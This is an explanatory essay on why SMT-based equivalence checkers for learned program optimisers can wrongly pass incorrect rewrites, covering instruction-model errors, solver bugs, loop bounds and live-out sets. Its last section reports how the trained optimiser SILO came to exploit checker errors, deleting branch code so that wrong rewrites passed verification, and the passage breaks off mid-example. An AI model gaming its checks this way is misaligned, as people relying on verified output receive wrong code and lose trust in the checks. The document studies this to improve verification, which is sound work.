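# Why automated verification alone is not enough for learned program optimisers: false positives in SMT-based equivalence checking and the role of human review

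## What does an SMT-based checker mean when it says two programs are equivalent?

Program optimisation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but runs faster, uses less energy or memory, or has smaller code. Most optimisation is done by compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. A compiler works through a long list of rewriting rules that experts wrote by hand, and programmers choose how aggressively it optimises. In the widely used compiler gcc, for example, the aggressive setting is called -O3.

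Rules of this kind mostly improve a few instructions at a time, and they miss some savings. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) gives the example of a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL. The gcc -O3 version assembles a 128-bit product from four separate multiplications. The processor has an instruction that computes the product in one step, and a version built around it is 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times as fast, but no chain of short improvements leads from the first version to the second. Superoptimisation is the search for programs like the second version, which are correct and more efficient than what an optimising compiler produces at its aggressive setting. *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) describes a superoptimiser as a combination of a search procedure, a cost function and an equivalence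 verifier.

In the original paper on the subject, Massalin enumerated instruction sequences in order of length and kept the first one that matched the old program on a set of test cases. This worked for sequences of up to 12 instructions, provided the system chose from only 10 to 15 kinds of instruction. Schkufza and colleagues' system, STOKE, instead mutates code at random and tends to keep changes that improve its score. A learned optimiser replaces the search with a trained model. In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs*, Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on functions from open-source projects.

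Random mutation and neural networks can both propose incorrect code, so the guarantee of correctness has to come from elsewhere. Proving an optimiser correct is hard even for a conventional compiler. LLVM, the compiler framework behind many C, C++, Rust and Swift tools, runs to about 2.6 million lines, and *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) calls a full proof of it impractical. The usual alternative is translation validation, which checks each of the optimiser's outputs against the corresponding input. This section uses two such checkers as examples. STOKE's validator compares pieces of x86-64 assembly, the instruction language of most desktop and server processors. Alive2 compares functions in LLVM's intermediate representation, the language in which LLVM does most of its optimising. Both rely on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over theories such as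 fixed-width integers has a satisfying assignment, a choice of values that makes it true.

### From instructions to a formula

STOKE's validator, described by Schkufza and colleagues, handles code without loops. It first models each register as a bit-vector, a row of 8 to 128 bits on which arithmetic wraps around as it does in hardware. It models memory as 64-bit addresses, each holding an 8-bit value. It then asserts that the old and new code start with the same values in every register and memory cell that the old code reads.

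Next the validator goes through the old program one instruction at a time and adds a constraint for each, relating the state before the instruction to the state after it. Chained together, these constraints describe the final state. The validator then does the same for the new program. Each constraint has to capture everything the instruction does, including effects that are easy to overlook. For example, copying the 32-bit register edx onto itself on x86-64 sets the upper half of the surrounding 64-bit register to zero, and the fast multiplication routine depends on this. For every pair of memory accesses, the validator adds a rule that if the addresses are equal, so are the values.

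Two programs rarely leave the whole machine in the same state, and they do not need to. Only the registers and memory listed in the live-out set must have matching final values. The choice of this set matters, as a small function from Shypula and colleagues shows. Both versions below take a 32-bit number in edi and return its absolute value in eax. Each instruction writes its result to its second operand.

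```
gcc -O3                    learned optimiser
movl %edi, %eax            movl %edi, %eax
sarl $31,  %eax            sarl $31,  %edi
xorl %eax, %edi            xorl %edi, %eax
subl %eax, %edi            subl %edi, %eax
movl %edi, %eax            retq
retq
```

The learned version saves a move. The two versions are equivalent if the live-out set contains only eax, but not if it also contains edi, because for the input 5 the first version finishes with 5 in edi and the second with 0. Under the normal calling convention, the caller doesn't read the value left in edi after the function returns, so the shorter version is fine. "Equivalent" always means equivalent on some live-out set, which a person or another program had to choose.

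The last constraint requires the two final states to differ somewhere in the live-out set. The validator sends the conjunction of all the constraints to the solver.

### The query worked by hand

Shrinking the example to 8 bits makes it possible to follow the solver's task on paper. Let *x* range from −128 to 127, with arithmetic modulo 256. The old program returns 0 − *x* if *x* is negative and *x* otherwise. The new one avoids the branch: it shifts *x* right by seven places, copying the sign bit as it goes, and uses the result *s* as a mask. The query is

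```
s   = x >> 7
new = (x xor s) - s
old = if x < 0 then 0 - x else x
old ≠ new
```

If *x* is zero or positive, then *s* is 0, the exclusive-or changes nothing, and *new* equals *x*. If *x* is negative, then *s* is eight ones in binary, which represents −1. The exclusive-or flips every bit of *x*, giving −*x* − 1, and subtracting −1 gives −*x*. So *old* and *new* agree in both cases, the last line of the query cannot be true when the first three are, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

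The formula is satisfied only by an input *x* on which the two programs disagree. The solver has shown, without running either program, that no such *x* exists, so the programs agree on all 256 inputs. An unsatisfiable formula therefore counts as success for the optimiser. Sasnauskas and colleagues call this method the standard technique.

Now suppose an optimiser drops the final subtraction to save an instruction, so that *new* is just *x* xor *s*. The solver finds the formula satisfiable and returns values that make it true, for example *x* = −1. The mask is then all ones, so *new* gives 0 instead of 1. These values are a counterexample, which anyone can check by running both programs on −1. STOKE adds each counterexample to the test cases that guide its search. An "unsatisfiable" verdict gives the user no values to check, so unless the solver also writes out a proof, the user has to trust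 the solver and the formula.

Half of all inputs expose that error, so a handful of tests would have caught it. Other errors are harder to find by testing. Suppose the program only needs to know whether the absolute value is negative, and an optimiser replaces the computation with the constant "no". For 8-bit signed integers, this is wrong only when the input is −128, because 0 − (−128) is 128, which does not fit into 8 signed bits and wraps around to −128. In the 32-bit version, a random test has about a one in four billion chance of hitting the bad input, and STOKE generates only 32 test cases by default. The solver can still find the error because it reasons symbolically about the bits instead of sampling inputs.

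Validation is slow, however. Schkufza and colleagues measured well below 100 validations per second on their benchmarks, compared with just under 500,000 test executions per second. STOKE therefore runs the tests first and calls the validator only for code that passes all of them.

### When no answer comes back

A solver may also stop without an answer. Alive2's solver uses a common method that turns the arithmetic into a circuit of and-gates and or-gates, then searches for inputs that make the circuit's output true. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that these circuits require especially heavy computation for multiplication-like operations and division, and that the amount grows quickly with the width of the numbers and the length of the code. Users therefore set a time limit, but a timeout doesn't show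 whether the programs agree.

Timeouts are common on real programs. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on five of them, including SQLite, while LLVM compiled them, limiting each solver call to one minute and one gigabyte of memory. Optimisation steps changed about 24,400 functions. Alive2 proved some 5,360 of the changes correct (22 per cent) and 84 incorrect. It ran out of time on roughly 5,470 and out of memory on 460 more, and over half of the total contained language features that it did not yet support. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5 per cent.

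When the checker can't decide whether two programs are equivalent, an automatic pipeline can either reject the rewrite, which may lose a good one, or accept it without the guarantee. LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide*, which covers one large family of small rewrites, advises contributors who hit a timeout to try numbers with fewer bits, then to switch off the check for certain undefined inputs, then to raise the time limit. If all that fails, the guide advises them to submit the proof they have anyway, and a human reviewer decides whether to accept the rewrite.

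### Loops and the limits of checking

For code without loops, on fixed-width numbers, equivalence can always be decided in principle, though the computation may take too long in practice. Once programs can loop, equivalence is undecidable in general. *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019) counts two functions as equivalent if, from identical starting states, both finish with the same memory and output registers, or neither finishes normally. For any program P, we can build a second program that runs P, discards its result and returns 1. This second program is equivalent to one that loops forever exactly when P never finishes normally. A checker that answered every such question correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

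Bounded checking avoids this problem by considering only executions that stay within a fixed bound on the number of iterations of each loop. The checker copies out each loop's body that many times, which leaves a long program without loops. Alive2 diverts every execution that exceeds the bound to a dead end and excludes it from the comparison. The verdict therefore covers only inputs whose loops finish within the bound.

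An example in the README of *STOKE*, whose later versions accept loops, shows how much a bounded check can miss. The program counts the ones in a 64-bit number by looking at the lowest bit, shifting right, and repeating until the number is zero. The processor has an instruction for this and a 32-bit variant that ignores the upper half of the register. A rewrite with the 32-bit variant fails only for numbers with a one in the upper half, and for those the original loop runs at least 33 times. With a bound of 8 iterations (the default is 2), the check covers only numbers below 256, so it passes the faulty rewrite.

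A higher bound covers more executions but takes more solver time. Lopes and colleagues recommend at least two copies of each loop even for optimisations that do not change loops, and as many as 64 where a compiler has merged 32 iterations of the old loop into one iteration of the new.

Some loops can be fully proved equivalent even though the general problem is undecidable. Churchill and colleagues' checker tries to do this by induction. In their running example, one function flips the bits of an array one element at a time and the other flips them two at a time. The checker runs both functions on test inputs and uses the traces to propose which moments in the two runs correspond and what relations hold at those moments, such as one between one function's position in the array and the other's counter. The SMT solver must then prove that each proposed relation still holds after every step,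 so the proof covers arrays of any length. Churchill and colleagues used this method to verify the loops that two compilers had restructured in 56 benchmarks, as well as a hand-tuned string routine from the GNU C library. When the method fails, the checker returns "unknown".

### Refinement

The definition of "equivalent" used so far, equal outputs for equal inputs, is the wrong test for compilers. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change the meaning of the code they optimise, in ways the language allows. Languages such as C leave the result of some operations undefined, and a compiler may assume that a correct program never performs them. LLVM distinguishes immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, after which anything may happen, from a milder kind in which an operation yields a marker called poison. Poison spreads through later arithmetic and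 causes a problem only where the program needs a real value, such as when deciding a branch.

Refinement is the one-directional relation that takes account of this. Liao and colleagues define it by three cases, which must hold for every input:

- If the old function triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the new one may do anything.
- If the old function returns poison, the new one may return any value, or poison, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
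- If the old function returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.

In the absolute-value example, replacing the question "is the absolute value negative?" with "no" failed for −128 because the negation wrapped around. In C, however, signed overflow is undefined, and LLVM can mark the negation accordingly, so that its result for −128 is poison. The second case then applies, so the new function may return anything for that input, including "no". This makes the same rewrite a valid refinement, although the reverse replacement would not be valid.

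Refinement can also be stricter than equality. Lopes and colleagues found that LLVM turned the sum *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* into (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*), with every addition marked so that overflow gives poison. The two sums are always equal in wrapping arithmetic. But suppose the numbers are 8-bit, with *a* and *c* equal to 100 and *b* and *d* equal to −100. Adding from left to right gives 0, 100 and 0, all within range. The new order starts with 100 + 100, which overflows, so the function returns poison instead of 0.

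To handle this, Alive2 represents each register as a value and a poison flag. It splits the query into smaller ones that test, among other things, whether the new function triggers undefined behaviour only where the old one does, whether it returns poison only where the old one does, whether the ordinary return values agree, and whether the new contents of memory refine the old.

STOKE's developers describe it in the *STOKE* README as a research prototype that nobody is actively working on. By contrast, Liao and colleagues report that the LLVM community has widely adopted Alive2 to vet transformations before accepting them. In its guide, LLVM tells contributors to include one or more Alive2 proofs in the description of each proposed rewrite. It also warns them against proving too little. For example, a proof about division by 123 doesn't cover other divisors, so contributors should use a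 variable and state any condition it must meet.

Bit widths can mislead in a similar way. Alive2 proves a rewrite for one width at a time, and the guide recommends narrow numbers to make proofs faster. The branch-free absolute value above is correct at 8 bits, but if the numbers are widened to 32 bits and the shift stays at seven, it returns 127 for the input 129.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

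A checker can make two kinds of error: it can accept an incorrect rewrite or refuse a correct one. The table shows invented counts for all four outcomes, right and wrong, for an optimiser that proposes 1,000 rewrites, of which 100 are correct.

| | Checker accepts | Checker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewrite is correct** | correct accept: 90 | false reject: 10 |
| **Rewrite is wrong** | false accept: 9 | correct reject: 891 |

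A false accept occurs when the checker passes a wrong rewrite as equivalent, and a false reject occurs when it rejects a correct one. STOKE's validator is designed to allow some false rejects in order to save time. It treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function whose only known property is that equal inputs give equal results, so it cannot confirm that multiplying by two is the same as shifting left by one place.

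Two rates describe the false accepts. The miss rate is the fraction of wrong rewrites that the checker accepts, here 9 of 900, or 1 per cent. The false-accept share is the fraction of accepted rewrites that are wrong, here 9 of 99, or 9 per cent. Although the miss rate is low, the false-accept share is rather worrying because the optimiser proposed so many wrong rewrites. Someone about to run the accepted code needs the false-accept share, which depends on the optimiser as much as on the checker.

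When published tests of checkers give an error rate, it tends to be the miss rate, which is the share of wrong rewrites that the checker accepts. Lopes and colleagues picked 36 publicly reported LLVM errors at random and found that Alive2 flagged 29 of them. If the other seven count as accepted, the miss rate on this sample is 19 per cent. The sample can't show what share of the rewrites Alive2 approves are wrong, because it contained no correct ones.

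Here, "false positive" means a false accept, where the checker reports that two programs are equivalent when they are not. Papers on finding bugs use the term for a false alarm about a correct program, which is a false reject in the table. Lopes and colleagues use this second sense when they set themselves the goal of a zero false-alarm rate. The goal suits a tool that reports bugs to busy compiler developers, who would soon ignore it if it kept raising false alarms. It also explains why Alive2 leaves executions beyond the loop bound out of the comparison, since reporting them as failures would raise false alarms. An optimiser that relies on the resulting verdict to replace code risks a false accept instead.

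## Where can a verdict of "equivalent" go wrong?

A verdict of "equivalent" relies on a trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the verdict to hold. This includes the description of what every instruction does, the checker's translation of both programs into a formula, and the solver's answer. It also includes the choices of how many loop iterations to cover, which outputs to compare and what to assume about the inputs. After the check, the assembler, linker and processor must also handle the code as expected.

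Mistakes in the instruction descriptions, the formula or the solver can make the checker report that two programs agree on certain inputs when they differ on the real machine. The loop bound, the choice of property to check and the tooling around the check can lead to a verdict that is correct but covers less than its readers assume. Either problem can let a wrong rewrite through. Fixing bugs removes only the false verdicts, so dealing with narrow ones requires checking a broader property or reading the verdict more carefully.

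### The description of the processor

*A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture* (Dasgupta, Park and colleagues, 2019) counts 996 instruction names in x86-64, each with several variants for different kinds and sizes of operand. The official manual describes these instructions informally, over about 3,000 pages, but a checker needs them described as formulas.

A wrong formula for an instruction often does no harm, because when both programs use the instruction in the same way, the error affects both equally. It becomes dangerous when a rewrite adds or removes the instruction and the error makes two different programs look equivalent.

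Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026), whose *sail-x86* formally describes 96 per cent of the instructions in Intel's manual, found an error in the manual that could cause a false verdict of "equivalent". The instruction `shl eax, cl` shifts the 32-bit register eax left by the number of places given in cl. According to the manual's pseudocode, it wrote nothing when that number was zero, but real processors still write eax back, which clears the upper half of the surrounding 64-bit register, rax. Suppose the old code skips the shift when the count is zero, and an optimiser deletes the apparently redundant test for zero. Under the manual's description, the two versions agree on every input. On a real processor, if the count is zero and rax holds 0123456789ABCDEF, the old version leaves rax unchanged and the new one changes it to 0000000089ABCDEF. Intel corrected the pseudocode in June 2026.

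People introduce further errors when they write descriptions from such manuals. *Stratified synthesis* (Heule, Schkufza and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that learns the descriptions from the processor instead. It starts with a small set of instructions with trusted descriptions. It runs an unknown instruction on many inputs and searches for a short sequence of known instructions that gives the same outputs. It then finds a second such sequence and uses a solver to compare the two. If they differ, the counterexample becomes a new test input, and the search continues until enough sequences agree. The method learned descriptions of 1,795 instruction variants. Where handwritten descriptions existed for comparison, the learned ones matched them for all but 50 instructions, and in each of those cases the handwritten description was wrong.

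Dasgupta and colleagues built on the learned descriptions and wrote the missing ones by hand. They also compared their work with STOKE's handwritten formulas for about 330 variants that the learning method had not reached, and found errors in 42 of STOKE's formulas. One was in the formula for addsubpd, which takes two pairs of floating-point numbers, subtracts in the lower position and adds in the upper. STOKE's formula reversed the two operations. If the old code adds in the lower position and subtracts in the upper, it produces 11 and 18 for the pairs (10, 20) and (1, 2). A rewrite that uses addsubpd gives the same result under STOKE's formula, but the processor produces 9 and 22.

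Heule and colleagues' method learned from the processor how instructions behave on registers, and assumed that the versions that read memory behave the same way. This assumption is false for movsd, which copies a 64-bit number into a 128-bit register. Copying from another register leaves the upper half of the destination unchanged, but loading from memory clears it.

Testing descriptions against hardware catches many such errors, but only for the combinations tested. Ueyama and Shinagawa ran about 140,000 tests on each of two processors, one from AMD and one from Intel, and gave ordinary two-operand arithmetic instructions 900 pairs of inputs at each width. Their model still had an error in cmpxchg, which compares its destination with rax and copies the destination into rax if they differ. The model also made the copy when they matched, which matters only if rax is itself the destination.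 No test covered that case until they measured the suite's coverage and added more tests. Booting operating systems on the model exposed further errors. One affected memory accesses that cross from one page to the next, which the single-instruction tests could not reach because they all used one simply arranged block of memory.

The problem also occurs outside x86-64. *InSPECtor* (2026) tested descriptions written in the language SLEIGH and found that incorrect or missing behaviour was the largest category of bug. The description of one 64-bit Arm instruction used "or" where the processor computes an exclusive-or.

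### From code to formula

Even when each instruction is described correctly, the checker must combine the descriptions into a correct formula, which is harder when programs branch. One of the checkers in Shypula and colleagues' experiments pairs each path through the old program with each path through the new one, then looks for an input that follows both paths and leads to different results. Two programs with two paths each give four pairs. If the checker dismisses one of them by mistake, it never compares the programs on the inputs that follow those two paths. Shypula and colleagues print a log in which this checker reports finishing early without modelling memory and then marks a pair as verified, although the rewrite had deleted the code behind a branch.

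Memory adds the difficulty that two addresses may turn out to be the same, which programmers call aliasing. In this example *p* and *q* are addresses:

```
old                       new
store 1 at p              store 1 at p
store 2 at q              store 2 at q
return the value at p     return 1
```

The new version avoids a memory read. It is correct as long as *p* and *q* differ, but if they are equal, the old version returns 2. The solver can find this counterexample only if the formula contains the rule that equal addresses hold equal values. An encoding that gives every pointer its own separate region of memory omits this case, so the formula becomes unsatisfiable and the rewrite passes. Such an encoding is tempting because the number of address pairs to compare grows quickly, with 20 memory accesses producing 190 pairs.

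Checkers also simplify formulas before sending them to the solver, and the simplification can be wrong. Heule and colleagues' learned descriptions were simplified with a rule that replaced *x* + 0 with *x* for floating-point numbers. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that this fails for negative zero, a separate value in floating-point arithmetic, because adding zero to it gives positive zero. A checker with this rule would let an optimiser delete the addition, even though a program that then divides 1 by the result would get negative infinity instead of positive infinity.

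An error in simplification can also make a checker reject equivalent programs. Ueyama and Shinagawa found a bug in the tool that builds their formulas, which produced a counterexample for two equivalent instruction sequences. Testing the counterexample tends to expose this kind of bug, but a wrong "equivalent" verdict comes with no counterexample to test. Lists of known checker bugs may therefore underrepresent those that cause false accepts.

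Researchers can look for both kinds by fuzzing, or feeding a tool large numbers of generated inputs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Equifuzz, a fuzzer for commercial tools that check whether a hardware design matches a C program. Chip designers approve designs based on these tools' verdicts. Equifuzz found several bugs in major products, including some that undermined "equivalent" verdicts. The bugs have since been confirmed and fixed.

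### The solver

A solver has a soundness bug if it gives a wrong answer. In an equivalence checker, a wrong "unsatisfiable" produces a false accept and a wrong "satisfiable" produces a false reject.

Winterer, Zhang and Su first tested the solvers Z3 and CVC4 (now succeeded by cvc5) with formulas built by fusing existing ones. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020), they report five soundness bugs in CVC4 from a four-month campaign. Its developers rated four of these as major, at a time when their bug tracker held only nine others of the kind. A second paper from the same year, *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, uses an even simpler method. The fuzzer swaps an operator in an existing formula for another that accepts the same types, then compares the solvers' answers. One of the bugs it found could lead an equivalence checker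 to accept a wrong optimisation, because Z3 answered "unsatisfiable" to a satisfiable formula about fixed-width integers, which contained an exclusive-nor with three operands.

The Yin-Yang project, which grew out of this work, has so far recorded 1,199 bugs in Z3, of which 386 are soundness bugs, and 465 in CVC4 and cvc5, of which 77 are soundness bugs. Newer fuzzers are still finding more. *Once4All* (2025), which uses a language model to write the programs that generate formulas, reports 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, four of them soundness bugs. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reports 18 confirmed bugs in Z3 and 19 in cvc5 from a six-month campaign, counting bugs of every kind.

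A fair amount of evidence suggests that solver bugs rarely affect the queries that optimisers produce. These queries are simple and mostly about fixed-width integers and memory, whereas fuzzers deliberately generate odd formulas. The soundness bug shown in *Typed Template Fuzzing* needed a formula that mixed integers with a cosine, and Z3's wrong answer was "satisfiable", so it couldn't have caused a false accept. Of the 43 bugs in *Once4All*, 35 made the solver crash, which produces no verdict. By the Yin-Yang project's count, about two in five of the Z3 bugs appeared only outside the solver's default mode. Winterer and colleagues themselves call both solvers "very stable and reliable". When Shypula and colleagues investigated the false accepts of their own optimiser, they blamed the checkers' models of x86-64, not Z3.

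However, the exclusive-nor bug shows that fixed-width arithmetic isn't exempt. Winterer's thesis, *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers*, reports soundness bugs in almost all the theories that the two solvers support. Relying on older code offers limited protection too, since three of the Z3 bugs in *Once4All* had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

These figures show how many solver bugs fuzzers can find, but not how often an optimiser's queries trigger one. Running the accepted queries through a second, independently written solver and counting the disagreements would measure this directly. Until someone does that for a given optimiser, the solver looks like a smaller source of false accepts than the instruction model. But that estimate comes mostly from queries about ordinary code, and an optimiser trained on the checker's verdicts may produce unusual code.

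### The loop bound

With a loop bound, the solver can answer correctly and the rewrite can still be wrong. Shypula and colleagues set their bound to four iterations, with a time limit of 150 seconds. Consider a function that adds up the *n* elements of an array, where *n* is zero or more, and a rewrite that replaces the loop with four conditional additions:

```
old                       new
s = 0                     s = 0
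i = 0                     if n > 0: s = s + a[0]
while i < n:              if n > 1: s = s + a[1]
    s = s + a[i]          if n > 2: s = s + a[2]
    i = i + 1             if n > 3: s = s + a[3]
return s                  return s
```

A check with a bound of four covers only arrays of up to four elements. The two functions return the same sum for all of these, so "unsatisfiable" is the right answer. On the array 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, however, the loop runs a fifth time and returns 5, while the rewrite returns 4. With the bound raised to five, the solver finds a counterexample of this kind.

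Ordinary tests would expose this rewrite as soon as one of them used an array with a nonzero fifth element, which is a good reason to run tests as well as the solver, as Shypula and colleagues did. But a rewrite can be wrong from the fifth iteration on without looking like a loop cut short. Suppose the old program starts with 1 and doubles it *n* times, and the new one computes (*n*⁴ − 2*n*³ + 11*n*² + 14*n* + 24) / 24 without a loop.

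| Iterations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| New program | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |

Longer formulas of the same type match the loop for five, six or more iterations before they fail. Raising the bound means that any wrong answer must come after more iterations, but it can't rule one out.

Fixed bit widths similarly limit a verdict. If a rewrite extends a number from one width to a larger one, Alive2 needs 2,016 separate checks to cover every combination of widths up to 64 bits. According to Liao and colleagues, earlier work commonly checked only a few selected widths.

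### The question put to the solver

If the live-out set omits a register that later code reads, a rewrite may leave anything there and still pass.

Ueyama and Shinagawa's experiment shows how much can depend on whether a checker compares one register. They asked a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to shorten 5,446 blocks of handwritten assembly from programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, and it proposed 789 rewrites. The checker proved 714 equivalent and refuted 41; the rest exceeded the time limit or did not assemble. In 39 of the 41 refuted cases, the model had deleted an instruction that adjusts the stack pointer, the register that keeps track of a program's working memory. The instruction looked useless because nothing later in the block read that register, but the code after the block needed it. The checker caught these errors because it always compares the stack pointer. If it had not, and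 the 39 rewrites had no other faults, it would have accepted 753 rewrites, of which at least 5 per cent were wrong.

Ueyama and Shinagawa identified the other live registers by tracing backwards through each function, and counted a register as live whenever they were in doubt. Shypula and colleagues, who needed live-out sets for tens of thousands of functions, instead compiled each function twice, without optimisation and at -O3, and started with every register in the set. Whenever tests or the solver-based checker found a register that differed between the two versions, they removed it, or just its upper bits, and repeated this until the set stopped changing.

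The method removes a register from the live-out set when two correct compilations leave different values in it, because the caller can't depend on such a register. But it also removes a register when the reported difference isn't real, for instance because the checker has a wrong description of some instruction. An error that would have caused a false reject then shrinks the live-out set. If the register held the function's return value, later rewrites could return anything and still pass. Shypula and colleagues guarded against the extreme case by discarding functions that the check could not distinguish from an empty program, or from one that always returns 0 or 1. They handled the heap, the memory that outlives a function call, with a single yes-or-no setting. If the two compilations appeared to leave different values in the heap, the check ignored the heap for that function, so a rewrite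 that omitted a heap write would pass.

An assumption about the inputs that is too strong can lead to a wrong verdict of "equivalent", just as a live-out set that is too small can. Souper, the superoptimiser built by Sasnauskas and colleagues, handles division by zero by adding an assumption to the solver query that it does not happen. This is reasonable where the old program already divides, because a zero divisor is undefined behaviour there and refinement allows the new program to do anything. But the old program might return 0 when *y* is zero and *x* / *y* otherwise, while the rewrite always returns *x* / *y*. If a checker also applies the assumption to the new program's division, it excludes *y* = 0, the only case in which the two programs differ.

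Ueyama and Shinagawa's check also relies on such assumptions. To keep the formulas manageable, it gives the registers used as array indices fixed small values. A rewrite that used only the lowest byte of an index would therefore pass the check but go wrong once the index reached 256. The paper acknowledges such limits and describes the two sequences as agreeing "on selected outputs under the stated assumptions", a qualification that the word "equivalent" omits.

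### What happens outside the check

What an equivalence check leaves uncovered depends on the stage of compilation at which it runs. Alive2 compares programs in LLVM's intermediate representation, so its verdict doesn't cover the later steps in which LLVM chooses machine instructions and assigns registers. STOKE compares assembly code, so users have to trust only the assembler and linker. Ueyama and Shinagawa's tool works one stage later and compares the machine code that the assembler produces.

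None of the formal descriptions of x86-64 discussed here cover other programs running at the same time. Suppose one part of a program stores a result in memory and then sets a flag to show that the result is ready, and an optimiser swaps the two writes. The final contents of memory are the same, so the swap is correct on a single processor, and a check that models only one processor accepts it. But another processor may read the flag before the new result is stored, and then read the old result.

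A verdict of "equivalent" may hold only for some processor models. Dasgupta and colleagues found that 322 of the 996 instruction names have outputs that the manual leaves undefined in certain cases. One such instruction, bsf, finds the position of the lowest 1 bit in a number. If the number is zero, Intel's manual leaves the destination undefined, whereas AMD's says that the destination keeps its old value. Ueyama and Shinagawa at first followed Intel's manual, and their emulator set the destination to zero. Linux would not boot because its kernel depends on the old value. Both processors they tested keep that value, so they changed their description of the instruction to match. A rewrite that passes a check against this description is correct on those processors, but it relies on behaviour that Intel's manual does not guarantee.

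### The same layers in a proved compiler

Even a compiler with a full mathematical proof can still produce wrong code. The C compiler CompCert has a computer-checked proof that the assembly code it generates behaves like the source program, provided the source has no undefined behaviour. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) goes through everything that could still lead to wrong code.

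Two of the layers look much better than in an SMT-based checker. There is no loop bound, because the proof covers executions of any length, and the proof assistant Coq replaces the solver. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that a compiler developer would accidentally trigger one without noticing. They report that none of the problems found in CompCert were in its verified parts, and that its releases have had far fewer bugs than those of ordinary compilers.

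The formal description of the processor can still be wrong. A version of CompCert for the Kalray KVX processor uses a special load instruction that returns 0, instead of stopping the program, when an address is invalid, and the formal description originally specified the same behaviour. But CompCert treats any address outside a program's variables as invalid, while the processor does so only if the whole page of memory is off limits. The real instruction may therefore return whatever is stored just past the end of a variable. A compiler pass that relied on the 0 would have produced wrong code with a complete proof of correctness, so the developers changed the result in the description to "undefined".

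Verification can also miss translation errors. The verified part of CompCert produces a data structure that represents the assembly code, and unverified code prints this as text. For a while, the Kalray version printed "nand" instructions as "and". Few programs use that instruction, and developers found the bug only when they compiled randomly generated programs. In another case, the code that expands a memory copy into individual instructions incorrectly tested whether two registers were the same. On four processor architectures, this led to wrong programs that compiled, assembled and linked without any error messages.

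The proof can also be too narrow. It covers a program compiled entirely by CompCert, not functions from other compilers that call into it. It also assumes that requests for memory always succeed, so in theory a proved optimisation could remove a programmer's check for failure, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does. In an error similar to a live-out error, the formal descriptions of several composite instructions left out registers that those instructions overwrite. This seems to have caused no wrong code, because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But if someone had added a common optimisation that leaves a function's return address in one of them, CompCert would have generated wrong code and every proof would still have succeeded.

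Finally, CompCert depends on an external assembler and linker and on the C library of the system it runs on. Most of the bugs Monniaux and Boulmé describe arose near that boundary, where the compiler expands and prints its instructions. They think researchers pay a great deal of attention to the logical foundations of such proofs and too little to this last stage. They mainly recommend validating CompCert's description of the assembly language, and of the conventions for calling other code, against the machines that run its output.

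## How did a trained model come to exploit two SMT-based checkers?

The version of the absolute-value function that saves a move instruction came from SILO (Self Imitation Learning for Optimization), a learned optimiser that Shypula and colleagues released in 2021 and presented again, with revised results, at a workshop in 2022. SILO is tiny by current standards, but the paper prints one of its wrong rewrites in full, along with the results from the two checkers that passed it. The paper also describes the training in enough detail to explain how the model came to produce such code.

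### The training loop

SILO works on single functions in x86-64 assembly. It reads gcc's unoptimised code and writes a new version. The new version succeeds if it behaves like the original and is more efficient than gcc's -O3 version.

Shypula and colleagues started with 1.61 million functions from C projects on GitHub and generated test cases for over 100,000 of them. After they determined live-out sets and filtered the functions, 25,141 were left: 19,819 for training, 2,193 for validation and 3,129 for testing. No project contributed to more than one group, so the test set measures how well the model's methods carry over to unfamiliar code.

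SILO's cost function estimates a program's running time in clock cycles. It adds up the times that STOKE's developers had measured for each kind of instruction on Intel's Haswell processors, once over every instruction in the function and once over only those that the tests execute.

For the first 88,000 training steps, the model learned to reproduce gcc's -O3 output. For another 5,000, it looked for something better by repeating this loop:

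1. Pick a batch of functions and have the model write a rewrite of each.
2. Run the tests and the checkers on every rewrite, and calculate its cost.
3. If a rewrite passes and costs less than gcc's version, put it in the training data in place of gcc's version.
4. Draw a batch from the updated data and train the model to reproduce it.

Once a rewrite has passed, the training treats it as the right answer for that function, and no later step checks it again.

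A rewrite passed if it matched the original on the tests and satisfied two checkers that use the SMT solver Z3, under the four-iteration loop bound and 150-second limit described earlier. One checker was STOKE's bounded validator, and the other came from the software that Churchill, Padon and colleagues (2019) released with their work on aligning loops. Shypula and colleagues combined the tests with both checkers because they had seen their models exploit gaps in the tests and errors in the checkers.

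An exploit here is a type of incorrect rewrite that passes the checks often enough for training to reinforce it. The word doesn't imply intent. SILO has no access to the checkers' code and is trained only on examples that they accept.

### The smtp_is_end function

Most of the exploits that Shypula and colleagues found in SILO's output deleted the code behind a branch. Their printed example is a function called smtp_is_end. In SMTP, the protocol mail programs use to send email, a line containing only a full stop marks the end of a message. The function receives the address of some text in the register rdi. It returns 1 in eax if the text starts with a full stop followed by a carriage return or line feed, the two characters that can end a line. Otherwise it returns 0.

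| Line | Old program | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `xorl %eax, %eax` | sets the result to 0 |
| 2 | `cmpb $0x2e, (%rdi)` | compares the first character with a full stop |
| 3 | `je .L1` | if they are equal, jumps to line 5 |
| 4 | `retq` | otherwise returns 0 |
| 5 | `.L1:` | marks the place where the jump lands |
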